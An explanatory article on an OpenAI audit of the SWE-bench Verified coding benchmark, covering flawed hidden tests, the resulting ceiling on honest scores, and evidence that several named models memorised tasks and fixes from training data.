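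Each task in the benchmark comes from a fault that programmers reported and fixed in one of 12 public software projects. The model gets the report and the unfixed code, and has to repair the fault. Hidden tests check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove bad tasks by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500.

For the audit, at least six experienced engineers examined each of 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

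- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded details that the task didn't specify. One imported a function named `get_annotation`, so a working solution that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra work. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a fix for three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

The 59.4% applies to the 138 problems that a model often failed, and the rate among the other 362 is probably lower. Even so, 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If a model could not pass any of those without inside knowledge, it could honestly score at most 83.6%, not far above the record of 80.9% at the time. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that accept *wrong* solutions, because models tend to pass those and the auditors looked only at failures.

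Separate evidence of contamination comes from GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, enough to add six points to a score. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that the parameter was added in a later version of the software. It may have learned this from the project's release notes without seeing the benchmark, and a search for copies of the test questions could easily miss such a source.

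To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task over 15 turns, trying different ways to get them to reveal what they remembered. GPT-5 had the official solution, so another model checked that it hadn't given too much away in the strongest cases. All three models knew details of at least some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a short piece of the task description. The description made part of the fix easy to guess, but the model also recalled a condition that it didn't mention.
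- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function for another task and quoted a programmer's comment word for word.
- Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task and its solution from little more than the task's identification number.

Results like Gemini's are hard to explain without exposure in training. But OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model recalled, or how many points this added to its score. It does report that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, partly because they had learned what the faulty tests required. A model may also have trained on a task it can't recall when prompted, so the method can detect contamination but can't rule it out.

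Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. When OpenAI questioned models about SWE-bench Pro tasks, it found fewer and milder signs of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete fix. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are also broken.
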